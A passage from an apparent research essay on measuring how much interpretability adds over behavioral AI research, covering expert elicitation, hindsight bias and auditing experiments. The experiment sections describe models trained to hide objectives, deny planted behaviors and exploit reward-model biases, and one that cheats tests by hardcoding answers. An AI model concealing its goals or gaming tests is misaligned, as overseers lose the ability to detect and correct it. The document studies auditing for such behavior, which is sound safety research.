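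More years of data would reduce the effect of chance, but they would still describe one decision by one team. Azoulay and colleagues could average over hundreds of scientists' deaths. A few laboratories do much of the interpretability research on advanced models, so there may never be many comparable departures. Even a perfect study of this one would mostly measure how replaceable sparse autoencoder research is, and interpretability also includes research on steering vectors and probes.

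Training programs could provide better evidence about D. A program that ranks its applicants could follow those just above and below its cutoff for several years and record whether they went into interpretability, behavioral research, other AI work or something else. If most of the people it narrowly rejected did AI safety research anyway, the program added fewer researchers than its list of graduates suggests. Azoulay and colleagues traced careers through a register of American medical school faculty. No comparable public register seems to cover AI companies, so the programs would have to collect these records themselves.

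## Asking experts when a discovery would have been made anyway

A funder can also ask people who know the research how long a finding would have taken without interpretability. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probability judgments from specialists. Governments and universities have used it to estimate quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as nuclear accident risks and the future melting of ice sheets.

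Nobody seems to have published an elicitation about the counterfactual value of interpretability. A questionnaire for one could look like this, with an invented model and finding:

> Suppose that model M writes less secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and that nobody has noticed this by March 1, 2026. Since January 2025, nobody has been able to examine a language model's activations or weights, or change them except by ordinary training. People still have everything published before then. Behavioral research teams have the same staff and budgets as in reality, and no reason to suspect M in particular. (1) What is the chance that nobody ever discovers this behavior? (2) If somebody does, how many months after March 1 will it be? Give a number with a 10% chance that the discovery comes sooner, then one with a 10% chance that it comes later, and then one for which sooner and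 later are equally likely. (3) Who would make the discovery, and what would they be doing at the time?

The wording removes the field from January 2025 but keeps its earlier papers, because removing it from the beginning would require the experts to imagine a decade of different history. It also leaves the behavioral teams unchanged, which makes this a surgical removal, so a funder would instead specify that some interpretability researchers had joined those teams.

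For the second question, experts give the 10th, then the 90th, then the 50th percentile of the delay, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The third question reveals the experts' assumptions. Someone who expects a discovery within two months because an attacker would exploit the bad code is describing a much worse outcome than someone who expects a routine test to catch it.

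A panel could have four interpretability researchers, four behavioral researchers and four machine learning specialists from neither field. The interpretability researchers know what the finding depended on, and the behavioral researchers know which tests they would have run. The outsiders know less about both fields but have less to gain from a particular answer.

### Reaching agreement or measuring performance

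In a Delphi study, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. For example, if one behavioral researcher points out that a standard test suite already varies the year, the others can shorten their estimates without publicly conceding an argument.

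The Sheffield framework relies more on conversation. The experts first write down their judgments privately, and a facilitator leads a discussion of why the judgments differ. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. This could work well for experts from two fields with different assumptions, because nobody has to adopt the other side's view. But a persuasive speaker can still influence the result, and a single agreed probability distribution may hide a serious disagreement.

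Roger Cooke's Classical Model combines experts' estimates without requiring them to agree. It gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the organizers know or will soon learn. Suppose an expert gives 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for 20 such questions. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, about two true answers should fall below the 10th percentile, eight between the 10th and the 50th, eight between the 50th and the 90th, and two above the 90th. If the counts are six, four, four and six, the expert's ranges are too narrow. An accurate expert would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time, and that probability is this expert's accuracy score. The method multiplies it by a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, and bases the weights on the product.

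The evidence for weighting is fairly strong. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analyzed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts did so badly that a statistical test rejected their probabilities at the 5% level. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, weighted panels outscored equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies.

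Cooke invented the method, and these tests show only that experts who do well on some calibration questions tend to do well on others. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, seven experts could receive either all the weight or none of it, depending on which 13 questions set the weights. Still, the Classical Model measures how good the experts are, whereas Delphi and Sheffield studies don't normally include questions that could reveal a poor panel.

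### Averaging probabilities and averaging dates

Suppose one person from each group answers the questionnaire, and a developer will decide in six months whether to release M more widely. The delays in this table are conditional on somebody eventually discovering the behavior. The last column also accounts for the chance that nobody does.

| | 10th percentile (months) | Median (months) | 90th percentile (months) | Never | Discovered within six months |
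|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral researcher | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0% | 79% |
| Outside expert | 4 | 12 | 36 | 10% | 19% |
| Interpretability researcher | 12 | 36 | 108 | 30% | 1% |
| Average of the dates | 6 | 17 | 51 | 13% | 10% |
| Average of the probabilities | 2 | 9 | 54 | 13% | 33% |

The six-month figures come from fitting a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, to each expert's answers.

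To average the dates, the organizers take the mean of the three medians (3, 12 and 36 months), which is 17 months. They do the same for the other percentiles. To average the probabilities, they choose a date and average the three probabilities that somebody will have made the discovery by then. For six months, these are 79%, 19% and 1%, which average to 33%. They repeat this for other dates to get the whole distribution.

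If the finding matters only for the decision in six months, averaging the dates implies that the discoverer added 90% of its value, while averaging the probabilities implies only 67%. The interpretability researcher's long delays push the average date so late that the behavioral researcher's confidence in an early discovery barely affects it.

Cooke and colleagues call averaging experts' dates or other percentiles "a very common and rather severe mistake". In their example, one expert is 90% sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of these ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the experts' probabilities instead gives weight to both of the original ranges.

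Averaging the experts' probabilities also gave better single predictions than averaging their medians in these studies. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged probabilities was quite close to 200. Across all the studies, the errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those from averaging probabilities with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from averaging them with performance weights.

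Dates also can't be averaged with "never", so the questionnaire has a separate question about the chance that the discovery would never have been made. The choice of weights may matter even more than the method of averaging. If one of these three experts got all the weight based on calibration questions, the chance of discovery within six months could be as low as 1% or as high as 79%, depending on the expert. An organizer should therefore publish each group's answers alongside the average.

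### Knowing how it turned out

Once people know about a discovery, they may find it hard to imagine that it could have been missed. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them for the probabilities of four possible outcomes (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of the original paper). Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Across several such stories, telling people that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points, even when it hadn't.

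In two further experiments, Fischhoff gave students tasks closer to that of a panel on interpretability, where a behavioral researcher would read about a finding and estimate when colleagues would have made it. In one, he asked students to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. In the other, he asked students to guess what others had said without knowing the outcome, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

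If hindsight bias raised the estimated chance of a discovery before the developer's decision from 33% to 42%, the discoverer's share of the value would fall from 67% to 58%, making interpretability look more replaceable than it was.

But the size of the bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a catalog of replications, lists one successful and two failed replications of the 1975 paper. The successful one had 890 participants and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in which people had to ignore the outcome, with 431 Brazilian participants, and found no significant difference. The combined effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12. The other failure also looked at symptoms of depression and reported its result in almost the same words, so it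 may not be independent. The team that succeeded also replicated a 1977 study of hindsight about the results of scientific experiments, with 608 people, and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. A panel's organizers should expect some hindsight bias, but they can't correct for it just by subtracting nine points.

Self-interest is harder to measure. Interpretability researchers benefit if the delay looks long, while behavioral researchers benefit if it looks short. Recruiting equal numbers from each field doesn't guarantee that these biases cancel, because one group may exaggerate more or have better arguments.

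Experts who exaggerate on this question will never get a bad score, because nobody will observe when the discovery would have happened without interpretability. Calibration questions, which have known answers, are a partial remedy if they resemble the real question closely enough. For example, the organizers could ask how long outside testers took to report a known flaw after a model's release, or how long a second team took to solve a protein structure that another team had kept confidential. An expert who consistently underestimates those delays probably also underestimates how long the discovery would have taken without interpretability. But experts can look up answers that are already public, and they have no reason to exaggerate on questions that don't affect their field's reputation.

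### Forecasts made before the result is known

Organizers can avoid hindsight by asking before anyone on the panel has seen the result. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, recommend collecting predictions of a study's results in advance. People often claim they already knew a new finding, and a record of earlier predictions shows whether they did. The three economists also built the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers can post short surveys asking others to forecast their results.

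*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined 53,298 forecasts for the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Forecasters with expertise in the relevant field were no more accurate than others, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

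In an earlier study by DellaVigna and Pope, 208 academic experts predicted how well 15 ways of motivating people to do a tedious task would work. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, and experts with more citations or higher rank did no better than the rest. Experts may not be needed for some predictions. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared the two on experiments from five studies of human behavior and reached the conclusion in its title.

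These results are compatible with Cooke's evidence that some experts are consistently better than others. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that people who forecast one study well tended to do well on others. Organizers of an interpretability panel should test candidates to find such people, because a list of publications probably won't identify them.

Dellavigna, Otis and Vivalt found in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* that the format of the question mostly didn't affect forecasts, but people gave higher numbers when a slider allowed a wider range. Letting experts type in the number of months instead avoids suggesting a maximum. Asking experts for a second round of answers may help less than expected. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, people who called themselves experts in the area were especially reluctant to change their forecasts after learning that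 the treatment didn't work.

A further problem for interpretability is that asking whether M writes worse code when the year is 2024 gives away the discovery. The organizers could hide it among nine false claims about M and ask the panel to estimate a delay for each, supposing it were true. The panelists wouldn't know which claim was real, so knowing that someone had found it couldn't influence their estimates. Writing nine equally believable false claims would take some work.

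The panel should estimate both how likely each claim is and how long its discovery would take, because behavioral researchers might have found even a surprising result. Suppose a model misbehaves when it sees one particular word from a list of 1,000. An expert has a 0.1% chance of guessing the word, so almost any answer will be a surprise. But a behavioral researcher could find it overnight with a script that tries every word.

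A discovery can also be unsurprising but very hard to replace. Experts might all predict that a model recognizes when researchers are testing it, but have no way to confirm this from its outputs if it never mentions the test. An interpretability study that confirmed it would surprise nobody. Surprise is better evidence of how much a result changed people's beliefs, which affects its gross value, than of how much later the result would have been found otherwise.

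### Reconstructing the delay from documents

Historians can also work from records made at the time. In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense's Project Hindsight traced about 700 research events behind 20 weapons systems. It classified 91% of them as technology and 9% as science, and almost none came from basic research without a practical goal. The National Science Foundation then paid for a study called TRACES, which went further back in time for five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder. TRACES attributed about 70% of the key events to research without a practical goal.

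The two studies differed in their cases and in how far back they looked, so their conclusions could easily conflict. Neither percentage estimates counterfactual value. A tracing study can establish that engineers used a piece of research, but they might have used something else if it hadn't existed.

Since 2014, the national assessment that helps determine British universities' funding has required case studies of their research's effects outside academia. The 2014 rules counted an effect only if it would not have happened, or would have been significantly smaller, without the research. But each university chooses and writes its own case studies, and it has a financial reason to make its research sound indispensable. Universities also don't have to estimate how long anyone else would have taken to make the same discovery.

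Documents are most useful when they show how close the rivals were. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, produced the transistor in the late 1940s. The inventors worried that researchers at Purdue University would get there first. Within months of John Bardeen and Walter Brattain's first design, their colleague William Shockley came up with another. Shockley knew about their success, so this wasn't an independent discovery, but it suggests that several people could have solved the problem.

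Claude Shannon's theory of information seems much harder to replace. Engineers had generally assumed that different kinds of signal needed different equipment, and few people expected a single theory of how much information any channel could carry. But the mathematician Norbert Wiener was working on a similar measure of information at the time. A historian would again have to use expert judgment to decide how much of Shannon's theory Wiener or others could have completed.

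For a finding about an AI model, the best evidence might be behavioral teams' test plans from the weeks before the finding became public. If one plan already included a test that could have revealed it, such as varying the year in the prompt, the finding would probably have been made soon anyway. A panel could read these plans before answering the questionnaire. Plans written before the discovery can't contain hindsight, but the people who choose which ones to show the panel can still be biased.

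### How much raters disagree

In the closest existing experiments, people estimated the value of research as a whole. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, had six researchers from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, compare 15 works. These ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher used an app that showed two works at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

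The researchers agreed fairly well on how to rank the work, but not on the size of the differences. One judged the most valuable work to be worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable, while another put the ratio at about four trillion. One researcher rated one of his own essays much higher than the others did, but rated a second piece he had written lower than most of them did.

Some raters contradicted themselves. One judged a work to be twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. This implies that the first was 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared them directly he said 33 times. Each rater spent only an hour or two on the exercise, and Sempere thinks more time would have helped. Some were also unsure whether "value" meant total value, counterfactual value or a Shapley value, which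 is a way of dividing credit among contributors.

Sempere's proposed improvement resembles Delphi. Raters would first make their own answers consistent, then explain them to each other before anyone combined them. He also ran an experiment on the AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, made in 2018. The raters in that experiment gave probability distributions instead of single numbers (Moss, 2022, *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*).

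Asking for a delay in months should produce less disagreement than asking for a work's total value, since the unit is familiar and raters don't have to judge how important the research was. The organizers could easily test this in a pilot by asking 12 people about ten findings, then asking again a month later in a different form, such as the chance that somebody else would have made each finding within six months. If a rater's two sets of answers implied very different delays, averaging them with the other 11 people's would give a precise number but wouldn't make it trustworthy.

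## Experiments that compare investigators with and without interpretability tools

An experimenter can give some investigators an interpretability tool, withhold it from others, and see which group finds more. The alternative is to ask experts how long researchers who study only a model's behavior would have taken to make a discovery, which experts can only guess.

A tool's uplift is the success rate of investigators who have the tool minus the success rate of investigators who don't. The comparison is fair only if both groups are equally skilled and have the same model to investigate, the same budget of time and queries, and the same transcript of the model's behavior. Most of these experiments use AI agents as investigators because an agent, unlike a person, can restart an investigation with no memory of the answer.

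### When better questions look like a better tool

Suppose an investigator with a sparse autoencoder discovers that a model opposes AI regulation, while an investigator who only chats with the model does not. The autoencoder may not deserve credit for the discovery, because the second investigator may never have asked about regulation, and the model might have revealed its opinion to anyone who did. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

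They also prove a limit on how much an internal tool can add. An investigator has to predict a model's yes-or-no answer, Y, to a new input, X. The investigator already has a transcript of earlier questions and answers, D, and any explanation the model has given of itself, V. The tool's output is W. Let A(…) be the highest accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in the brackets and the new input. Then

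0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The last term, I, is the conditional mutual information between the model's answer and the tool's output. It measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has all the other information. It is measured in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin flip provides about 0.69 nats.

The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always chooses the likelier answer, so the tool can raise the predictor's accuracy only by changing the answers' probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits how much a given amount of information can change those probabilities on average.

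If the transcript leaves the answer at 50–50 and the tool always makes one answer 55% likely, the tool supplies 0.005 units of information, and the bound and the actual gain in accuracy are both 5 percentage points. If the transcript already makes "yes" 80% likely and the tool moves that to 70% or 90%, the bound is about 13 points, but the actual gain is zero because "yes" remains the best guess either way. If the tool only repeats what is in the transcript, the information and the gain are both zero.

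These limits apply to perfect predictors. A real investigator may overlook something in a long transcript and benefit from a tool that points to it, even though a more careful reader wouldn't have needed the tool. An experiment can therefore measure real uplift from a tool that adds no information, if the investigators without it made poor use of the information they had.

### A model trained to hide its objective

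Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Anthropic had invented 52 biases for reward models, which are AIs that score another model's answers during training. One bias was favoring recipes with chocolate, even when it was unsuitable. Anthropic taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models had these biases, and trained it to exploit some of them and never to reveal why. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit.

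To win, a team had to attribute the model's odd behavior to errors in reward models and list the biases. Three of the four teams succeeded, and their breakthrough was finding a small set of documents in the training data that described the biases. The fourth team failed, and it was the only one Anthropic had not allowed to see that data.

This result doesn't isolate what interpretability contributed, because the teams differed in their access to both the model's internals and its data. And if exactly one of the four teams failed at random, it would be the team without data a quarter of the time. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

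The best team needed one researcher for 90 minutes, who had the model read a description of an AI with concerning behaviors, looked through the autoencoder features that became active, and found one for reward-model bias. Anthropic was astonished at first, but then found that searching the training data for text with a similar meaning to the description worked equally well. So the autoencoder had no advantage over somebody who could search the data, though it may still have had one over an outside tester, who usually can't see a company's training data.

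In another test, the autoencoder did better. Searching the training data for something like a chocolate omelette recipe turned up only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote its recipe were for reward-model bias, and Anthropic could show, by switching them on and off, that they caused the model to add chocolate.

In July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game and reported that interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. A single agent won 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, which is about the chance that at least one of four independent attempts would succeed. Pooling added no new tool, so if an experiment allows one side more attempts, researchers could easily mistake the effect of those attempts for a benefit of the tools. Anthropic had also developed its agents on this game, so they may do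 worse on others.

### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested far more models. They planted one of 14 behaviors, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in each of 56 copies of an open model. Half of the copies learned the behavior from examples and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

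In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that agents limited to ordinary chat succeeded about 37% of the time, compared with over 50% for the best behavioral tools, which use a second model to write many varied prompts. In the revised paper, the figures were 35.5% for chat and 58.0% for the best tool. Internal tools had mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, agents with internal tools did nearly four points worse than agents without them.

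Some of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues tested had learned to be skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the March results for one group of models, agents that could only chat never discovered this behavior, while agents with an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) discovered it 88% of the time. The revised paper also gives results for other tools. Agents succeeded once in 16 runs with chat alone, 14 times with the activation oracle, and 15 times with each of two behavioral tools, so the oracle had no uplift over either behavioral tool.

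No internal tool helped agents discover another behavior, in which models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Agents with one of the behavioral tools discovered it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

The behavioral tools had an advantage because they could send the model 100 prompts at once, and the outputs didn't count toward the agent's budget. Three of the five internal tools returned results from the same 50 generic prompts every time, whatever the agent suspected. Matching the budgets more strictly might have narrowed the gap. But sending prompts takes few resources, so behavioral researchers could still send a great many if interpretability didn't exist.

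*AuditBench* also gave each agent only one special tool, so it doesn't measure how much an internal tool adds to a behavioral one. If a behavioral tool finds 58% of behaviors and an internal tool finds 40%, an auditor with both could find anywhere from 58% to 98%, depending on how much the tools' findings overlap. A funder of interpretability needs to know where in that range the result falls, because auditors can use both kinds of tool.

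### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

Zhong and colleagues designed an experiment to control for the elicitation confounder. They trained 720 small models to use ten facts to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car given its brand, price and condition. Each model followed its own hidden rule, a decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to give a true explanation of their decisions, another third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

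Every investigator saw the same ten randomly chosen decisions by a model. Some also got the model's own explanation or the output of one internal tool. A language model wrote down the most likely rule, and a second model applied it to the 90 remaining cases. This table gives the percentage of those cases predicted correctly.

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
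|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| None, but a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradients measure how much the model's answer would change if part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this method. When models explained themselves truthfully, relevance patching improved results by about six points over seeing only the models' decisions, but asking the models for their reasons helped more. An experimenter who hadn't tried asking would have credited all six points to interpretability. When explanations were false or missing, asking helped little or made results worse, while gradients and relevance patching added about three to five points. Other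 internal tools gave no reliable benefit.

The gradient methods identified which facts mattered better than those scores suggest. On a combined measure of how many relevant facts investigators found and how many irrelevant ones they avoided, investigators scored 78% with relevance patching and 62% with only the model's decisions, for models with no explanation training. They often named the right facts but got the cutoffs wrong, such as the price above which the model wouldn't buy. Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. Scores from several of them depended more on which fact was being scored than on whether it was part of the hidden rule, so price might always score highly whether or not the model used it. Gradient scores depended mainly on whether the fact was part of the rule.

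Even the gradient methods were compared against weak baselines. The program in the last row of the table, which has no access to the model's internals, takes a vote among decision trees that fit the ten decisions. On models with false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching, but its design relies on the fact that the rule is a tree. At least some of the apparent value of looking inside the model could therefore have come from better analysis of the same behavior.

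The investigators also couldn't choose their own questions. With that freedom, a behavioral researcher would change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changed, which is a slower way to learn roughly what a gradient measures. When investigators had only three decisions to work from, relevance patching led by about ten points on models with false explanations or no explanation training. Its lead shrank as the number of decisions grew.

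The table also doesn't measure what a tool adds to the model's explanation, which is what the bound concerns. It compares the tool with the explanation, and an investigator with both might have done better than 81.8%.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

In all these experiments, researchers had planted the behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behavior that arose by itself. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. It flags unexpected responses, then edits the prompts to find out what causes those responses. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", but its results could exceed "max". When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the number of responses with the error fell from 26 of 30 to one.

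Karvonen and colleagues used these edits to create a set of questions with known answers. An agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurred. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

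None of the three tools helped. Over 1,294 questions about Gemma, agents that only read the transcript had an AUROC of 0.814, and agents with a tool had between 0.808 and 0.812. Changing the number of tool calls made no difference, and neither did replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the investigator. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did noticeably worse with two of the tools. Karvonen and colleagues even had another AI agent spend a night trying to improve the instructions for using the tools. Karvonen was the lead author of an earlier paper on activation oracles, so the team had no obvious reason to want this result.

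The tools usually detected both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the cause in only three of the 479 cases where the edit changed the behavior. Agents that used the autoencoder were more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. This raised their accuracy from 74% to 81% when the edit had no effect and lowered it from 73% to 63% when it did, so the two changes roughly canceled out.

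Some defenders of these tools think they are more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They described each behavior to older language models, which couldn't have read about the cases in training, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The test covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have affected what they included. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right.

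Companies already use interpretability tools in the safety reports they publish with new models. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these case studies don't include a comparison with somebody who only read the transcript, so nobody can tell how much the tool added. They recommend separating what the transcript already shows from what only the tool reveals. A simple way to do this would be to have a colleague read the transcript and write down an explanation before anyone looks at the activations. If the tool then leads to the same explanation, it has provided confirmation, which can be valuable, but not a discovery.

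### Why the results differ

Training a model to have one unusual behavior tends to leave an unusual trace in its activations. For example, the activations of a model that has learned to oppose regulation may represent regulation even when nobody has mentioned it, so an investigator can look for whatever is out of place. In CHIVE, the cause of the behavior was an ordinary part of the prompt that any reader could see. Karvonen and colleagues think this difference explains why the same kinds of tool helped in earlier games and failed in theirs.

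The agents in these experiments also had different tasks. A vague hint about where to look can help an agent find an unknown behavior, but an agent predicting the effect of an edit has to know what causes what, and a list of active concepts is much less useful for that. Gradients are closer to what such an agent needs, but neither *AuditBench* nor CHIVE tested them. CHIVE also excluded tools that change a model's activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. Its result is strong evidence about three tools that read activations, but much weaker evidence about interpretability in general.

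These tests may be unrepresentative. A planted behavior may be easier to find than one that emerges from ordinary training, in which case *AuditBench* would overstate the uplift. CHIVE's behaviors are natural but mostly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly than a model that makes a simple mistake, in which case CHIVE would understate the uplift. Nobody yet has a large set of natural, sophisticated behaviors with known causes that could settle this.

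CHIVE's correct answers are also behavioral. They come from editing a prompt and counting responses, which anyone who can query the model could do without an internal tool. The test therefore covers only questions that behavioral researchers can answer, while companies mostly want internal tools for other questions, such as whether a model recognized a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but consider failure on simple, checkable questions a bad sign for harder ones. That seems right for claims about what caused a behavior. It is less clear for claims that the model represented some fact, because such a claim could be true and important even if the fact had no effect on the model's behavior in that case.

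Investigators may also fail to make good use of a helpful tool. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigating agents asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Some agents with a misleading tool spent their time on false leads. A more capable investigator might learn much more from the same output.

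This objection also applies to behavioral tools. Agents never used the behavioral tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered one. When agents operated three of the behavioral methods alone, their success rates were around 35%, no better than with chat. Once a second model wrote the prompts, the rates rose above 50%. Internal tools might improve as much with the same kind of help. But CHIVE used a much more capable investigator than *AuditBench* did, and the tools still did not improve its results.

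### From hours to years

An uplift of 80 percentage points may correspond to only a short delay in discovery. For AI regulation, agents with the activation oracle needed 1.1 runs on average to find the behavior, while agents limited to chat needed about 16. If a run takes an hour, the oracle saved about 15 hours. The chat-only average is based on one success in 16 runs, so the true figure could be anywhere from about three runs to 600. Someone would also have to recognize the right answer among 160 guesses, which could take longer than the runs.

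A tool with a small average uplift can still reveal something that investigators would otherwise have found much later. Suppose a tool makes no difference for 19 out of 20 behaviors but always reveals the twentieth, which behavioral tests would never find. The average uplift is only five percentage points, but if the twentieth behavior is dangerous, finding it could matter more than everything else the tool does.

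Experiments like these also begin after somebody has chosen a model and told the investigators that there is something to find. Outside the experiment, deciding to investigate a model may take months, and interpretability research can affect that decision by showing people what kinds of problem to expect. Investigators without the tool benefit from this knowledge too, especially if they are AI agents trained on the field's papers. The measured uplift therefore excludes what both groups have learned from the field, even though they wouldn't have that knowledge if the field had never existed.

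A longer trial could come closer to measuring the field's effect. Two groups of teams would study the same newly trained models for a year or more, with equal money, staff and computing. Only one group would have access to the models' weights and activations. Both could develop new tools and choose what to investigate, and neither would see the other's results. Teams would submit sealed, dated claims to blinded judges, as in the census of matches between the two fields.

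The trial's most useful data would be the dates of discoveries. For each important finding by the teams with internal access, the dates would show how much later the other teams made the same finding, or that they hadn't by the end of the trial. With enough findings, this would give a direct estimate of the rediscovery rate, λ, for behavioral research.

Such a trial would be hard to run. The organizers wouldn't know the correct explanations for natural behaviors, and judges might be unable to check a claim about a model's internal state, so the organizers would need to plant some behaviors as well. If one team found a dangerous flaw, an independent monitor would have to disclose it immediately, and no one would learn how much longer the other teams would have taken to find it.

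A trial comparing investigators with and without interpretability tools would have to be large. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 55% takes about 170 investigations in each group, assuming the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. It takes more if each team does several investigations, because one team's results tend to resemble each other. AI agents could run this many investigations cheaply, but unless their training left out the interpretability literature, they would already know the field's past discoveries, as human teams would. Even a successful trial would therefore estimate only what interpretability adds from the day the trial begins. Estimating the value of everything the field had published before then would require another method.

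## How to divide credit when either field could have made the discovery

Suppose an interpretability team and a behavioral team report the same hidden trigger to a developer on the same morning. Fixing it is worth 100 units, and either report would have persuaded the developer to fix it. The developer would still have gained the 100 units without the interpretability team, so that team's counterfactual value is zero, and the same is true of the behavioral team. But if neither team had existed, the developer would have gained nothing.

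This is overdetermination, and the two counterfactual values add up to far less than the teams achieved together. If the developer had needed both reports, the values would instead add up to 200 units, twice what the teams achieved, because removing either team would lose all 100. Each value correctly describes what would happen without one team, but their sum isn't the value of the two teams' work together.

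### What two teams do together

In a 1984 book, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered a case in which two men shoot him at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. Neither man makes him worse off, given what the other does. Parfit argued that the men act wrongly because they harm him together, and that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. He defined such a group as the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. By that rule, the two teams are together responsible for the 100 units, and a third team that found nothing is not.

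Parfit (1988) partly changed his mind in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*. His book had suggested that each gunman acted wrongly. He now thought that, judged only by the actual effects, the two acted wrongly together but neither did individually. He also thought that someone deciding what to do needs to consider only the expected effects of their own act.

Nobody knows beforehand which research teams will succeed, so it helps to value a team by how much it adds in expectation. Suppose finding the trigger is worth 100 units and each team has an independent 80% chance of finding it. The behavioral team alone is worth 80 units on average, and adding the interpretability team raises that to 96. The interpretability team therefore adds 16 units in expectation, even though the behavioral team will probably find the trigger without it.

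### Causing a discovery and making a difference to it

More often, one team makes the discovery first. Suppose a probe reveals the trigger in March, and a behavioral team would have found it in November. Philosophers call this preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as a case where either of two routes to an outcome might have been sufficient, but one operates and prevents the other from operating.

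David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) proposed that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each depends on the one before. Suppose the behavioral team hears about the probe's result and cancels its tests. The fix now depends on the interpretability team's report, which depended on the probe, so the probe caused the fix even though the developer would eventually have fixed the trigger without it.

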